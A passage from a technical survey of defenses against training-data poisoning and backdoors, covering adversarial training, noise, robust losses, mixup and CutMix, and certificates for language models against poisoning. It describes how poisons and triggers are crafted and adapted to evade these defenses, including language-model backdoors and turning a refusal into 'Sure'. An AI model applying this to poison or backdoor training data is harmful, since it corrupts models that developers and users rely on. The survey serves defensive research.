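The experiments used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 20 randomly chosen targets or triggers per attack. MetaPoison optimizes the poison by simulating several steps of the victim's training. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poison images in feature space. The hidden trigger attack plants a backdoor by slightly changing training images, without showing the trigger in them. The table gives attack success rates.

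| Attack | What the developer trains | No defense | Defense trained on the same attack | Defense trained on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, pretrained | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
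| Poison frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against gradient matching also protected the network against the other attacks, often better than training against those attacks directly. But 20 trials is a small sample, and an attack that fails in all 20 could still have a true success rate of about 14%.

The defense lowers accuracy and takes much more compute. In training from scratch against gradient matching, it reduced clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours. When only the last layer was retrained, it increased training time from 8 minutes to 40.

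Using a larger share $s$ of each batch as poison strengthens the defense. Against Bullseye Polytope with only the last layer retrained, the attack succeeded 90% of the time at $s = 0.25$, 70% at $s = 0.5$ and 10% at $s = 0.75$, where clean accuracy was 88.6%. Ordinary adversarial training with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel cut the attack's success to 5%, but accuracy fell to 77.8%. DP-SGD with little noise kept accuracy above 91% but stopped no attacks. With the most noise tested, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time, and accuracy fell to 69.8%. Two filters that delete suspicious images stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, although this setting favors filters because the poison images cluster around one target.

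Geiping and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defense where they could. They found that the attacker does best by training a substitute model with the same defense and settings, then crafting poison against it. In the experiments that start from a pretrained network, the attacker knew that network exactly. They also tried running the defense inside the attacker's optimization, but this made the poison weaker, and a better attack may exist.

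Visible triggers were harder to defend against. The attacker pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the training images. Without a defense, the backdoor worked 69.9% of the time when the patch was a noisy checkerboard and 79.7% when it was a Firefox logo. Searching for the worst patch during training took about six hours and helped little. Pasting random noise patches reduced success to 29.8% for the checkerboard but only to 66.1% for the logo, so the network had mostly learned to ignore noise. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes in patches from other training images, reduced both to about 26% with almost no loss of accuracy and no extra training time.

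### Small changes to every input

Some attackers aim to ruin the whole model by slightly altering every training image, so certificates that hold only for a limited number of altered examples don't help. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved that ordinary adversarial training limits the damage.

Let $D$ be the distribution of clean data and $\hat{D}$ the distribution after the attacker has moved each input by at most $\varepsilon$. For any model $f$ and loss $\ell$,

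$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-\hat{x}\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The left side is the average loss on clean data, which the developer cares about but can't measure. Adversarial training on the poisoned data minimizes the right side. The inequality holds because each clean input $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version $\hat{x}$, so $x$ is one of the inputs the maximum covers.

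The result depends on several conditions:

- The poisoned examples keep their correct labels.
- The developer's $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the attacker's, measured by the same distance.
- The developer treats the examples as an unordered sample. An attacker who can exploit the order in which the model sees them is not covered.
- The inequality concerns whole distributions, so a model that fits a finite training set well must also generalize.

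The bound concerns an average, so it does not protect a particular target. It can also be too large to be useful, even if the model does well on clean data. Developers usually search for the worst change by gradient steps, which may miss it, so the loss they measure can be below the true maximum. Tao and colleagues suggest certified training methods as a possible replacement.

One study tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against six poisoning attacks that could change each color value by up to 8 of 255 levels. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on clean data and between 9.4% and 61.4% on the poisoned sets. Adversarial training gave 85.2% on clean data and between 82.8% and 86.7% on the poisoned sets. Adding random noise of the same size barely helped against most of the attacks.

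One of the simplest attacks added the same random pattern to every image of a class. The patterns took about six seconds to generate, and ordinary training on the altered images gave 10.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The network apparently learned the patterns instead of the image content. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 84.6%, because a network trained this way can't rely on a pattern that small changes can erase.

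A developer who doesn't know the attacker's $\varepsilon$ may choose a value that is too small, which leaves the poison effective, or too large, which lowers accuracy. But in other CIFAR-10 experiments, a value below the attacker's was often enough. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the same pattern and notes that researchers have since designed poisons to survive adversarial training with larger values.

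### Poison aimed at adversarial training

An adaptive attacker can also target the test-time robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows how this works in a simple model of the data. Each input has one strong feature, which averages $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and many weak features, which average only $+\eta$ and $-\eta$.

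Suppose the weak features average $\eta = 0.1$ toward the correct class and the attacker can shift each feature by $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The attacker shifts each weak feature in the training data 0.2 toward the correct class, which raises their average to 0.3. Adversarial training assumes a test-time shift of 0.2 toward the wrong class, which would still leave an average of 0.1 toward the correct one, so the model learns to use the weak features. On clean test data they average only 0.1, so the assumed shift makes them favor the wrong class. With 300 weak features and little random variation in each, accuracy under this test-time attack is below 1%.

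Here the developer needs a training radius of $\varepsilon + \eta$, or 0.3, to make the weak features useless. A radius of $2\varepsilon$ is enough for any data distribution, because a manipulated test input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a clean one, which lies within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version. The 2022 paper recommends about $1.5\varepsilon$ to $1.75\varepsilon$ in practice. The attack is consistent with the earlier theorem, which bounds loss only on clean test inputs.

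### Friendly Noise

Generating poison in every batch is slow. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, instead add noise to the training images, which takes little computation. They observed that when an attacker matches gradients within a small pixel budget, the altered image ends up in a small region where the training loss rises steeply. As the network reduces its loss there, it learns the attacker's perturbation. Adding a little noise to the image changes its gradient considerably, so the poison stops working.

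The developer first trains for five passes over the data, adding only random noise. Then, for each image $x_i$, the developer looks for the largest noise that hardly changes the network's output:

$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda\|\epsilon\|_2.$$

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's predictions with and without the noise, and the second rewards larger noise. This "friendly noise" stays fixed for the rest of training. The developer also adds new random noise each time the image is used in training. Both kinds of noise were limited to 16 brightness levels per pixel, the same limit as for the poison in most of the CIFAR-10 tests below, where 1% of the images were poisoned.

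| Attack | What the developer trains | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network | 75% | 0% | 93.50% | 91.52% |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor | Whole network | 91.72% | 31.20% | 93.36% | 91.31% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 35% | 92.13% | 79.35% |
| Poison frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 30% | 92.12% | 79.07% |

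Liu and colleagues also tested the defense of Geiping and colleagues, with $s = 0.75$, against gradient matching. Like Friendly Noise, it stopped the attack. Its accuracy was 91.29%, but it took 4.5 hours, compared with 37 minutes for Friendly Noise. But when only the last layer was retrained, Friendly Noise lost about 13 points of accuracy, and about a third of the attacks still succeeded.

It is unclear how much the friendly noise contributes. With a limit of 32 levels, friendly noise alone reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 10%, with an accuracy of 91.73%. Uniform random noise alone, with the same limit, reduced the success rate to 0%, with an accuracy of 91.61%, which is about as good as the combination. Two other types of random noise lowered accuracy by about two points more. The tests used 20 poisoned datasets, so one success changes the success rate by five percentage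 points.

Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack by giving Sleeper Agent's optimization samples of the random noise and, in a second version, friendly noise from earlier runs as well. Success against the defense rose from 21.5% to about 31% in both versions, but the standard errors were about nine points, so the increase could be chance. They argue that an attacker must account for $2^p$ possible noise patterns on an image with $p$ pixels. But the poison only has to work on average, and an attacker can estimate that from samples, as existing attacks already do for random crops and flips. The adaptive attack still succeeded in almost a third of trials, and Liu and colleagues tried only this one way of adapting it.

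### Losses that limit badly fitted examples

A robust loss function leaves the data alone and changes how strongly each example pulls on the model. Let $u_y$ be the probability that the network gives to the training label $y$. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. Mean absolute error (MAE) is a common alternative, and Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise between the two:

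$$L_{CE} = \log\frac{1}{u_y}, \qquad L_{MAE} = 2 - 2u_y, \qquad L_{GCE} = \frac{1-u_y^{\,q}}{q} \quad (0 < q \le 1).$$

Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) approaches cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0 and equals half of MAE at $q = 1$. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the network's score for the training label.

| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | GCE, $q = 0.7$ | MAE |
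|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on the examples that the model fits worst, which often include mislabeled ones. Mean absolute error (MAE) produces very small gradients on these examples, but also on correctly labeled examples that the model hasn't learned yet, which slows training. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 10% if there are ten classes, and 0.1% if there are 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the MAE gradient with respect to the labeled class's logit is only about 0.002.

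Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved when a loss tolerates random label errors. They call a loss symmetric if its sum over all $k$ possible labels is a constant $C$, whatever the network predicts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f(x), i) = C.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE), summed over all $k$ possible labels, is always $2k - 2$ because the predicted probabilities add up to 1. For cross-entropy, this sum has no upper limit. For generalized cross-entropy (GCE), it varies within a bounded range, which is about 11.4 to 12.9 with ten classes and $q = 0.7$.

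Now suppose each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. If $R(f)$ is the average loss of a model $f$ with correct labels, its average loss with noisy labels is

$$R^{\eta}(f) = (1-\eta)R(f) + \frac{\eta}{k-1}\big(C - R(f)\big) = \frac{C\eta}{k-1} + \left(1 - \frac{\eta k}{k-1}\right)R(f).$$

The noise multiplies the loss on correct labels by a scaling factor and adds a constant. The scaling factor is positive as long as $\eta < (k-1)/k$, so the model with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on correct labels.

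With ten classes, the limit on the share of wrong labels is 90%. With MAE and 60% of the labels wrong, the loss on the noisy labels is $1.2 + R(f)/3$, where $R(f)$ is the loss on clean labels. A model with a clean loss of 0.2 gets 1.27 and one with a clean loss of 0.5 gets 1.37, so the better model still has the lower loss. At 90%, every label is equally likely whatever the true class, so the labels carry no information about it. Below that limit, the noise shrinks the differences between models, so the developer needs more data to tell them apart.

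In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with cross-entropy on MNIST fell from 99.4% to 58.9% accuracy when 60% of the labels were wrong. With MAE, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 30.8% with cross-entropy and from 78.1% to 53.3% with MAE. The theorem describes the model with the lowest possible expected loss, which training on a finite dataset may not find.

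Later researchers tried to keep the tolerance to label noise while making training easier. According to *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023), developers can make any positive loss symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all labels, or average a robust loss with cross-entropy. Because symmetric losses usually underfit, *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) proposes a wider family that includes them.

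### Why the theorem doesn't stop an attacker

Random label errors are spread over the whole dataset, but an attacker can concentrate errors on a group of very similar inputs. If a share $p_i$ of the group's labels is class $i$ and the network gives that class probability $u_i$, the average MAE on the group is $2 - 2\sum_i p_i u_i$. This is lowest when the network gives all its probability to the most common label. If 100 training images closely resemble a target photograph of a dog and the attacker relabels 60 of them "cat", predicting "cat" minimizes the MAE on the group. Those 60 flips are 0.12% of CIFAR-10's training labels, far below the 90% limit.

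Ghosh and colleagues also cover noise rates that vary from input to input, but they require each rate to stay below $(k-1)/k$ and the wrong labels to be spread evenly over the other classes. For noise that depends on the true class, they require the correct label to be more likely than any particular wrong one, and the best model to have zero loss on clean data. An attacker who chooses both the images and the false label can violate all of these conditions.

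The theorem doesn't protect against poison with correct labels. The noise rate is zero, so the theorem only guarantees the model that the developer would get from the same altered images without label noise, which is the poisoned model. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) explains how correctly labeled images can still do harm. When an attacker adds features that the network associates with another class, training on the image resembles training on a mislabeled one. Networks trained on such images couldn't correctly classify the clean originals. A robust loss might reduce the influence of poison that is hard to fit, but probably not that of a pattern repeated across a whole class, which a network fits easily.

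### Recent tests

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, adapted adversarial training to label flips chosen by an attacker. They report that conventional adversarial training doesn't defend adequately against these flips, and Tao and colleagues' theorem requires correct labels. FLORAL, the method Bal and colleagues propose, trains a support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary depends on a weight for each training example. In each round, a simulated attacker flips the labels of $k$ examples chosen at random from the $B$ with the largest weights. The developer then takes a training step on the flipped labels and adjusts the weights to satisfy the classifier's constraints.

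Choosing a few of the top examples at random keeps the method from settling on one fixed set of flips. The simulated attacker sees the model's weights, so an attacker who knows less should be weaker. Bal and colleagues tested the classifier on three published label attacks. They report that as the number of flips grew, it was more accurate than other robust methods and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Their proof shows that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium between the developer and the simulated attacker, but it gives no certified radius for a prediction.

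Work on robust losses in 2026 still focuses more on label noise than on attackers. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to make a loss symmetric and reports promising results on random, class-dependent and naturally occurring label errors. None of these tests includes an attacker who adapts to the loss. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) cautions that a loss with proven noise tolerance may not be fully effective in practice, because networks tend to memorize wrong labels late in training.

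## Strong data augmentation and input mixing

To raise accuracy, developers use data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images on every pass through the data, usually by flipping or slightly cropping them. Stronger versions combine several images into one, which also weakens many poisoning attacks. They are convenient because they need only a small change to the training code, and most add little training time.

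### Mixing images and labels

Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportions:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda = 0.7$, a dog blended with a cat gets the label "70% dog, 30% cat". In $k$-way mixup, the developer blends $k$ images.

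Cutout blacks out a random box in an image and keeps the label unchanged. CutMix fills the box with the same region of another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If a 16-by-16-pixel box from a cat photograph covers part of a 32-by-32 photograph of a dog, the label is 75% dog and 25% cat. MaxUp makes several augmented versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

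A targeted attack bends the decision boundary so that one target image falls into the wrong class while its neighbors stay in the right one. Mixup makes such small misclassified regions harder to create, because the network has to give intermediate labels to blends of training images. Mixing also dilutes the poison. In an equal blend of four images, a perturbation of 16 brightness levels shrinks to 4, and the poisoned image's label has only a quarter of the weight.

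A visible trigger only needs a reliable link between the patch and a label. CutMix can break that link, but mixup may preserve it.

### When a whole class carries the trigger

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. For the backdoor test, they pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch onto training images of one class and kept the correct labels. They then added the patch to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the test with 20 runs instead of four.

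| Training method | Attack success, 10% of the class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

Suppose the patched class is "truck" and every truck in the training set has the patch. Under mixup, a blend that is 25% truck shows the patch at 25% strength. The patch's strength always equals the truck share of the label, so the network can predict that share from the patch alone, without learning what trucks look like.

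CutMix breaks this match. If a box from a deer photograph covers the patch, the label may still be 75% truck although no patch is visible. If a small box from a truck photograph contains the patch, the whole patch is visible but the label may be only 10% truck. The network therefore does better if it learns to recognize trucks.

The accuracy figures support this explanation. A network that recognized nine classes as well as usual but misclassified every clean truck would have an accuracy of about 85%, which is what ordinary training and mixup gave.

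This also explains why the 2020 paper reports that CutMix increased validation accuracy by 9%, from 85% to 94%. The baseline is an undefended network trained on the same data with the whole class patched, so CutMix mostly recovered accuracy that the poison had destroyed. With 10% of the class patched, accuracy rose only from 94% to 95%. Attack success under CutMix was also higher in the 2020 test, at 36% with the whole class patched, but that figure averages only four runs.

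In this test, filters that delete suspicious examples must either keep some patched images or delete every truck. When the attacker patched 10% of the class, two such filters left attack success at 44.0% and 48.3%, about the same as without a defense.

### Crafted perturbations and an attacker who adapts

The 2020 paper also tested gradient matching, which *Witches' Brew* (2020) introduced. The attacker altered 1% of the training images by up to 16 brightness levels to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. In the adaptive version, the attacker crafted the poison on a substitute network trained with the same augmentation as the victim. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

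| Training method | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

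The claim in the paper's title, protection without an accuracy tradeoff, holds only for the weaker defenses. Mixup, CutMix and cutout lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against them at least 60% of the time. Four-way mixup and MaxUp protected better but lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 percentage points.

CutMix did worse than mixup against the ordinary attack and better against the adaptive one. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attacker can rely on the whole perturbation appearing in a mixup image, but can't know where CutMix will cut. With 20 runs, though, the difference between 60% and 72% could be chance.

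MaxUp was more accurate than DP-SGD with the stronger noise and resisted the adaptive attack better. At least in the 2021 experiments, Borgnia and colleagues modified DP-SGD to clip the gradient of each batch as a whole, because the network's batch normalization ruled out the standard method of clipping each example separately. This limits the length of the update, but one poisoned image can still dominate its direction.

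The 2021 paper also compares an attack success rate of 86.25% for DP-SGD with 5% for four-way mixup. Judging by the 2020 results, the DP-SGD figure comes from the adaptive attack and the mixup figure from the ordinary one. Against the adaptive attack, the rates are 86% for DP-SGD and 55% for four-way mixup.

Results on other attacks varied. When the developer retrained only the last layer, mixup and CutMix each reduced the success of "poison frogs" from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope, the forerunner of Bullseye Polytope, still succeeded 70% of the time with mixup and 50% with CutMix, compared with 95% without a defense. On ImageNet, mixup reduced the success of gradient matching from 90% to 50%, and four-way mixup reduced it to 30%, but these figures come from only ten trials.

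### DP-InstaHide

InstaHide was an earlier method that tried to hide private images by mixing them and multiplying the result by a random mask. Researchers soon broke it. DP-InstaHide replaces the mask with random noise, which allows a proof of differential privacy. Each training image is

$$z = \frac{1}{k}(x_1 + \dots + x_k) + \eta,$$

where the $x_i$ are $k$ different images drawn at random from the $n$ in the training set, and $\eta$ is noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\sigma$.

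The proof compares the training set with a copy that lacks one image. The missing image would have been in a given mixture with probability $k/n$. When an image is in a mixture, it moves the average by at most $1/k$, provided that no two images are more than 1 apart when the differences are added up over all pixel values. Laplace noise then limits the change in the probability of any outcome to a factor of $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$. If the developer makes $T$ mixtures, the mixed dataset is $(\varepsilon, 0)$-differentially private with

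$$\varepsilon = T \ln\left(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}e^{1/(k\sigma)}\right) \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

Any model trained on the mixtures has the same guarantee. The upper bound on the right shows that mixing $k$ images makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than noise alone.

With $n = T = 50{,}000$ and $\sigma = 16/255$, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 256,000 without mixing, 5,470 with two-way mixup and 211 with four-way mixup. Mixing helps greatly, but even the lowest of these values is useless as a guarantee. By the bound of Ma and colleagues, one poisoned example can cut the attacker's expected cost by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, a number with more than 90 digits at $\varepsilon = 211$. Reaching $\varepsilon = 1$ with four-way mixup would require $\sigma \approx 1.1$, so the typical noise on a single pixel value would exceed the largest total difference between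 any two images.

The real guarantee is probably even weaker. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if these range from 0 to 1, two images can be up to 3,072 apart, not 1 as the calculation assumes. The calculation also covers only 50,000 mixtures, or one pass over the data. If the developer makes new mixtures on each of 40 passes, $\varepsilon$ is 40 times larger.

The measured protection was much better than the theorem guarantees. MaxUp with Laplace noise of scale 16/255 completely stopped the adaptive gradient matching attack, although the theorem covers only mixup. Borgnia and colleagues found that the theory predicted the success of mixup with noise "surprisingly well". The theory may predict which settings work better, since wider mixtures and more noise lower both $\varepsilon$ and attack success. But an $\varepsilon$ of 211 is too large to explain why the attack failed. Mixing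 and noise probably disrupt the attack's small perturbations directly, so an attack that doesn't depend on small perturbations might still succeed.

### Attacks that survive augmentation

The Sleeper Agent backdoor uses gradient matching, and its trigger appears only at test time, so the training images contain no patch for augmentation to cut up. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) reports that mixup lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 from 85% to only 70%. DP-SGD lowered it to 13%, but clean accuracy fell to 70%. The paper did not include CutMix in this comparison.

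Mixing also fails when the attacker alters every training image, because there are no clean images to dilute the poison. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, accuracy was 15.9% with mixup, 10.1% with CutMix and 8.1% with cutout, compared with 83.0% for adversarial training.

How well augmentation removes a backdoor also depends on the trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested whether mixup and cutout could erase a backdoor that a network had already learned. Against the BadNets trigger, mixup reduced attack success from 100% to 68% and cutout reduced it to 28%. Against the Trojan attack, success rates were still 96% after mixup and 50% after cutout. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when the transformed images resemble the trigger.

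Attackers can also design triggers to survive a particular augmentation. Contrastive learning already uses augmentation, since it trains a network without labels by matching differently augmented versions of the same image. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) optimized a trigger for this setting, and the attack's success rate was 99.13% even when the developer blurred the training images. An earlier attack largely failed under the same blurring.

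*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studied clean-label backdoors in datasets enlarged with generated images. Adding these images made most existing backdoors less effective on average, but a backdoor designed for this kind of augmentation had a nearly perfect success rate on two datasets and 39.91% on a third with 196 classes.

Attackers can exploit augmentation code, since developers often take it from outside libraries. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) planted backdoors by changing that code. One version used CutMix as the trigger. Checking the labels is less likely to reveal this version, because ordinary CutMix also changes labels.

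### Later evidence and other kinds of data

CutMix has worked well against patch triggers in self-supervised learning. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) found that i-CutMix, a version for unlabeled images, raised accuracy on triggered images from 42.9% to 70.5%, and proposed that it does so by making the network rely on the whole image instead of small regions. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tested i-CutMix against a patch on images of rottweilers. Attack success was low, and accuracy was higher than with a published filter. Combining i-CutMix with a filter worked better than the filter alone.

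Evidence from 2025 and 2026 neither clearly confirms nor overturns the early results. In semi-supervised learning, where only some images have labels, *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) found that mixup did not damage the trigger in a poisoned image. Its method relies on two other steps to reduce attack success from 90% to 1%, and uses mixup to regain the accuracy lost in those steps. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares its defense with ten others on ten backdoor attacks, but the ten defenses do not include plain mixup or CutMix. The strongest support for CutMix therefore still comes from tests with small patches on small photographs.

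Augmentation can be less effective on other kinds of data. *Active Poisoning* (2024) tested added noise, frequency shifts and other changes on recordings of brain activity, and found that they generally gave no significant protection against backdoors.

Text can't be mixed directly as images can, but a developer could blend the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words. If every example of a class contained the trigger phrase, though, the phrase's strength in the blend would still match that class's share of the label, as with mixup and the patch.

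Splicing passages from different documents is closer to CutMix. But in the language model attack of Souly and colleagues, the gibberish comes right after the trigger phrase, so most cuts would keep or remove both. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses CutMix as a baseline defense only for images and compares against different data-cleaning methods for text.

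## Whether certificates can reach large language models

The certificates described so far mostly cover classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. A language model writes a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each from a vocabulary of about 50,000. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker) describes two obstacles to certifying generated text by voting.

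The first obstacle is that each token depends on the ones before it. If 50 models vote on the tenth token of an answer, the DPA certificate for that vote holds only if the first nine tokens stay the same. Poison that changes the third token changes the input to every later vote, so the certificate for the tenth token no longer applies.

The other obstacle is the number of possible answers, since there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens. If each of 50 models wrote a complete answer, probably no two would match exactly, so each answer would get one vote.

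### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two properties that a developer could certify. An answer is stable for a given poisoning budget if no attack within the budget changes any of its tokens. It is valid if no attack within the budget can make the model produce a harmful output the developer named in advance.

Stability suits answers in which every detail matters, such as the quantities in a laboratory procedure, but it is too strict for most text. If poison changes "You should clean the surface with water" to "To clean the surface, use water", the answer is not stable, even though the change is harmless. Validity concerns only whether the attacker can make the model write a phrase on the developer's list, such as "mix bleach with ammonia". If the attacker gets "combine ammonia and bleach" instead, and that phrase is not on the list, the certificate still holds.

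To certify stability, the developer trains one model per shard, as in DPA, and has the models vote on the first token. Each model then adds the winning token to its input, and they vote on the second, and so on. The certified radius for the first $L$ tokens is the smallest of the $L$ separate radii, even though each token depends on the ones before it. If the budget is within every radius, the first token can't change, so the models vote on the second token with the same input as before, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

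To certify validity, the developer gives the models the prompt followed by the beginning of the harmful sentence and calculates how much poison would make them continue with the sentence's next token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius over all the tokens. This is more cautious than necessary, because the attack fails if there is any token in the sentence that the attacker can't induce within the budget.

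### Electing one particular token

Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm for the validity radius, finds the least poison that makes one chosen token win. That is usually more than the amount DPA finds, which is the least poison that makes the winner lose to any rival.

Suppose 50 models vote on the first token of an answer to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 20 votes, "I" gets 17, and two other harmless tokens get 8 and 5. The harmful answer begins with "Sure", which gets none. If two corrupted models switched from "Sorry" to "I", "I" would win 19 to 18, so the first token is stable against only one insertion or deletion.

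Making "Sure" win is much harder. The attacker has to give it more votes than any other token, which takes the fewest changes if each vote comes from whichever token is in the lead. Moving three votes from "Sorry" to "Sure" brings "Sorry" down to 17, level with "I". Ten more changes bring both down to 12, and "Sure" wins with 13. With only 12 changes, "Sure" would have 12 votes, while "Sorry" and "I" would still have 25 between them, so one of them would have at least 13.

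In general, let $v_t$ be the votes for the target and $v_c$ the votes for each other token $c$. If the target loses ties, the attacker needs the smallest $m$ for which

$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\big(0,\; v_c - (v_t + m - 1)\big) \;\le\; m.$$

The left side counts the votes the attacker must remove so that every rival falls below the target's new total of $v_t + m$. In the earlier vote of 33 to 12, the attacker must change 11 votes for the token with 12 to win. The count is exact if one poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote, but as with DPA, a real attacker may need more examples.

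### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to finish each vote before any can continue. Instead, each model can write a phrase of $m$ tokens, and the models can vote on the phrases. The same certificates apply, with phrases in place of tokens. Short phrases work reasonably well because only a few different ones usually receive votes, but long phrases split the votes among too many candidates.

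Ghitu and Wicker tested phrases of five tokens. For validity, this cut computation by about a factor of five and gave similar guarantees. Later phrases in an answer had larger radii than early ones because the models tended to converge on standard refusals such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that". A large radius can therefore mean that the models agree on a stock sentence.

Ghitu and Wicker consider conversations in which the user may question a harmful answer, and they count the attack as successful only if the model repeats it. The attacker then has to change several votes with one poisoning budget, so a collective certificate can guarantee more than separate ones. Ghitu and Wicker adapt the integer program from the collective certificate for bagging to a target token. This guarantee is useful against attackers who need to succeed repeatedly, but if a single harmful answer is enough,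 the relevant certificate is the one for that answer.

### Certified tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a model that chooses which software tool to call, a common task for AI agents. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters, on each shard. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the pretrained ones fixed. They counted a call to any valid tool other than the ensemble's choice as the harmful output.

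| | Accuracy | Median radius | Time per answer on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without fine-tuning | 40% | | 0.3 s |
| 500 models, LoRA on all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 s |
| 500 models, LoRA on the last three layers | 54% | 163 | About 25 s |

A radius of 249 is close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. It covers 249 inserted examples, or 0.5% of the data, but only half as many replaced ones. Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one GPU. The third version is faster because the models share the first 13 layers, which run only once per input.

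Ghitu and Wicker compare the ensemble with the untuned model but not with one fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. The gain from 40% to 67% therefore shows that 100 examples per model are enough to learn something useful, but not how much accuracy the developer loses by splitting the data. The task is also close to classification, with 150 possible tools, so the results don't show how well the certificate works for longer, freer text.

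The radius may be too high, because the last line of the algorithm as printed adds the target's starting votes to the number of changes. If 300 models vote for one tool and 200 for another, the printed formula gives 250, although 51 changes are enough for the second tool to win. If the experiments used that formula, some radii near 250 could come from close votes. If they didn't, the median means that the 500 models were nearly unanimous on at least half of the test cases. That is plausible, since the models all started from the same pretrained model and were trained on only 100 examples each.

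### Certified preference tuning

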